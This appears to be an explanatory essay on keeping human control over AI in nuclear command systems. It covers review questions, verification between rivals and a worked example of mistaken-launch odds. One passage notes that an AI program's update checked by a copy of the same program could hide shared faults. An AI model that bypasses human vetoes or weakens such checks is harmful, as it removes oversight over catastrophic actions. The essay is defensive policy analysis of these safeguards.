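An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, an idea borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. A ceiling would oblige officials to take accidental launches as seriously as failed ones. But Carter's objection to a single probability applies here too.

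### Questions for a reviewer

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) makes the most specific suggestions for what a review should cover. The Rome Declaration came from a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts, and it called for fail-safe reviews that deal with AI. Nikita Gryazin of the network, which works on European security, wants reviewers to test whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Combining his list with proposals from Kimball, Hayes and Williams gives an illustrative, unofficial set of questions about separation.

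To check whether any software could produce a valid order by itself, a reviewer would establish who or what can reach each part of an emergency action message, and whether one program could collect the codes, compose the message and send it. The public record does not settle this for the United States. It shows that people work in the command centres, but not which steps the equipment would block without them.

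Kimball's proposal to keep warning programs physically disconnected from launch authority depends on whether data flows only one way across the boundary. Engineers can build a one-way link from an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software at either end can send data back. But a launch control centre has to receive orders, so its boundary must let some messages in. The reviewer would need to list each kind of incoming message and ask what checks it.

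To check that each barrier fails independently, the reviewer would look for common suppliers, software, power supplies and staff, because one shared weakness can undo several barriers. Diagrams may be out of date, so it would help to switch off one component during an exercise and see what else stops working.

*Who can change the equipment, and who checks the change?* The check is weak if the same contractor writes, tests and installs an update. The weakness is harder to notice if an AI program writes the update and a copy of the same program reviews it. The form would have two signatures, but both copies might miss the same faults. Every significant change also means asking the other questions again. Hayes notes that communications equipment changes much faster than missiles do, so a test result can become outdated even if the missile hasn't changed.

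*Do leaders know which assessments came from AI?* Gryazin considers this a minimum, along with the ability to challenge a program's assumptions and the time to disregard it. The question belongs in the review because a president could act on a false report even if the other four questions had good answers.

### What could rivals verify?

Countries can count one another's missile silos from space. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers partly because states could check it with their own intelligence. Human control can't be photographed in the same way, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that each country has its own understanding of human control, so two governments might not agree on what an inspector should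 look for.

If Russian officers were allowed to watch a simulated launch in Wyoming, they could see two Americans turn their keys and switches together, but not whether some other route to the missiles bypassed the crew, as the Soviet Perimeter system did. To prove that no such route existed, the host would have to reveal the design of its whole command network, which would help an attacker. Someone could also change the software after the visitors left.

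Most proposals would therefore require less than proof. Gryazin suggests that states start by exchanging their principles on human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreeing how to contact one another about an AI incident. His model is the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states share information about conventional forces and announce large exercises in advance. He says that states holding AI talks in that setting should not seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems. For the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT, he recommends a common agenda on human control and on how warning systems treat AI-produced assessments.

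Kimball would go further and have nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI and what they have done to limit the risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds independent audits. An auditor from the country concerned could see secret designs and publish only a conclusion, but a rival would then have to trust the auditor. States could share research more easily than designs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends publishing work on fail-safe methods wherever this would not harm national security. A rival could then adopt a good safeguard without learning where anyone else had installed it.

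Some physical measures are easier to observe than any software. If a country stores warheads miles from its missiles, satellite images may show vehicles moving the warheads. Gryazin favours lowering the readiness of nuclear forces because it gives leaders more time. A better chance of seeing a change would be another benefit. Satellite observation would not work for submarines on patrol, which depend on staying hidden.

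In the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's feature article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Another feature in the issue is about reducing the risks of integrating AI into nuclear operations.

A project called Firebreaks is trying to define such safeguards. The Arms Control Association runs it with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, earlier recommendations on AI in nuclear operations were "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to have specialists draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear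 states whether the policies would work there. The last stage matters for any agreement because a rule designed for American crews and keys might do little in a country that relies on different barriers. The exercises can test whether a safeguard is workable, but they can't verify that a rival has adopted it.

### Is a promise worth having if nobody can verify it?

In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion article in Townhall, a former American nuclear war planner wrote that "arms control that cannot be verified is theater." He argues that inspecting every line of code is a fantasy because anyone can copy an AI model. He would limit what others can observe, such as military deployments and very large amounts of computing power. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) also lists the difficulty of verifying international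 agreements among its five principles for using AI responsibly in this field.

The former planner wants states to negotiate a ban on "autonomous authorization of strategic attack", even though such authorization is among the hardest things to observe. His own test seems to rule out this ban. He may think stating the limit is useful anyway, and there is a good argument for that.

The argument is that a state does not need its rival's cooperation to benefit from keeping people in control. A country that scraps missiles while its rival secretly keeps them may end up weaker. A country that keeps its launch crews while its rival secretly automates is still less likely to start a war by mistake. Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier dead hand example, that an automatic system has a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis and that an officer with a veto cuts this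 to 0.03 per cent. The chance that at least one of two rivals launches by mistake is then:

| Arrangement | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| Both automatic | 1 − 0.997² ≈ 0.6 per cent |
| One automatic, one with an officer | 1 − (0.997 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.33 per cent |
| Both with an officer | 1 − 0.9997² ≈ 0.06 per cent |

One country can remove nearly half the danger on its own, without verifying anything. Removing most of the rest depends on the other country, and the sceptics' doubts about that are reasonable. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may believe that it gains more from automation than it risks, and an unverified promise gives a rival little reason to think otherwise. The promise could also do harm if a government relied on it and neglected its hotlines or its own warning checks.

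Even imperfect verification can discourage cheating. Defectors, intercepted messages and careless officials have exposed many military secrets. Rewiring dozens of control centres would give them more to expose than a single software update, so physical barriers are somewhat easier to verify than promises about code, even without inspections. But secrecy can hold for years, as it did with Perimeter, and a rival might not learn of a breach until long after it happened.
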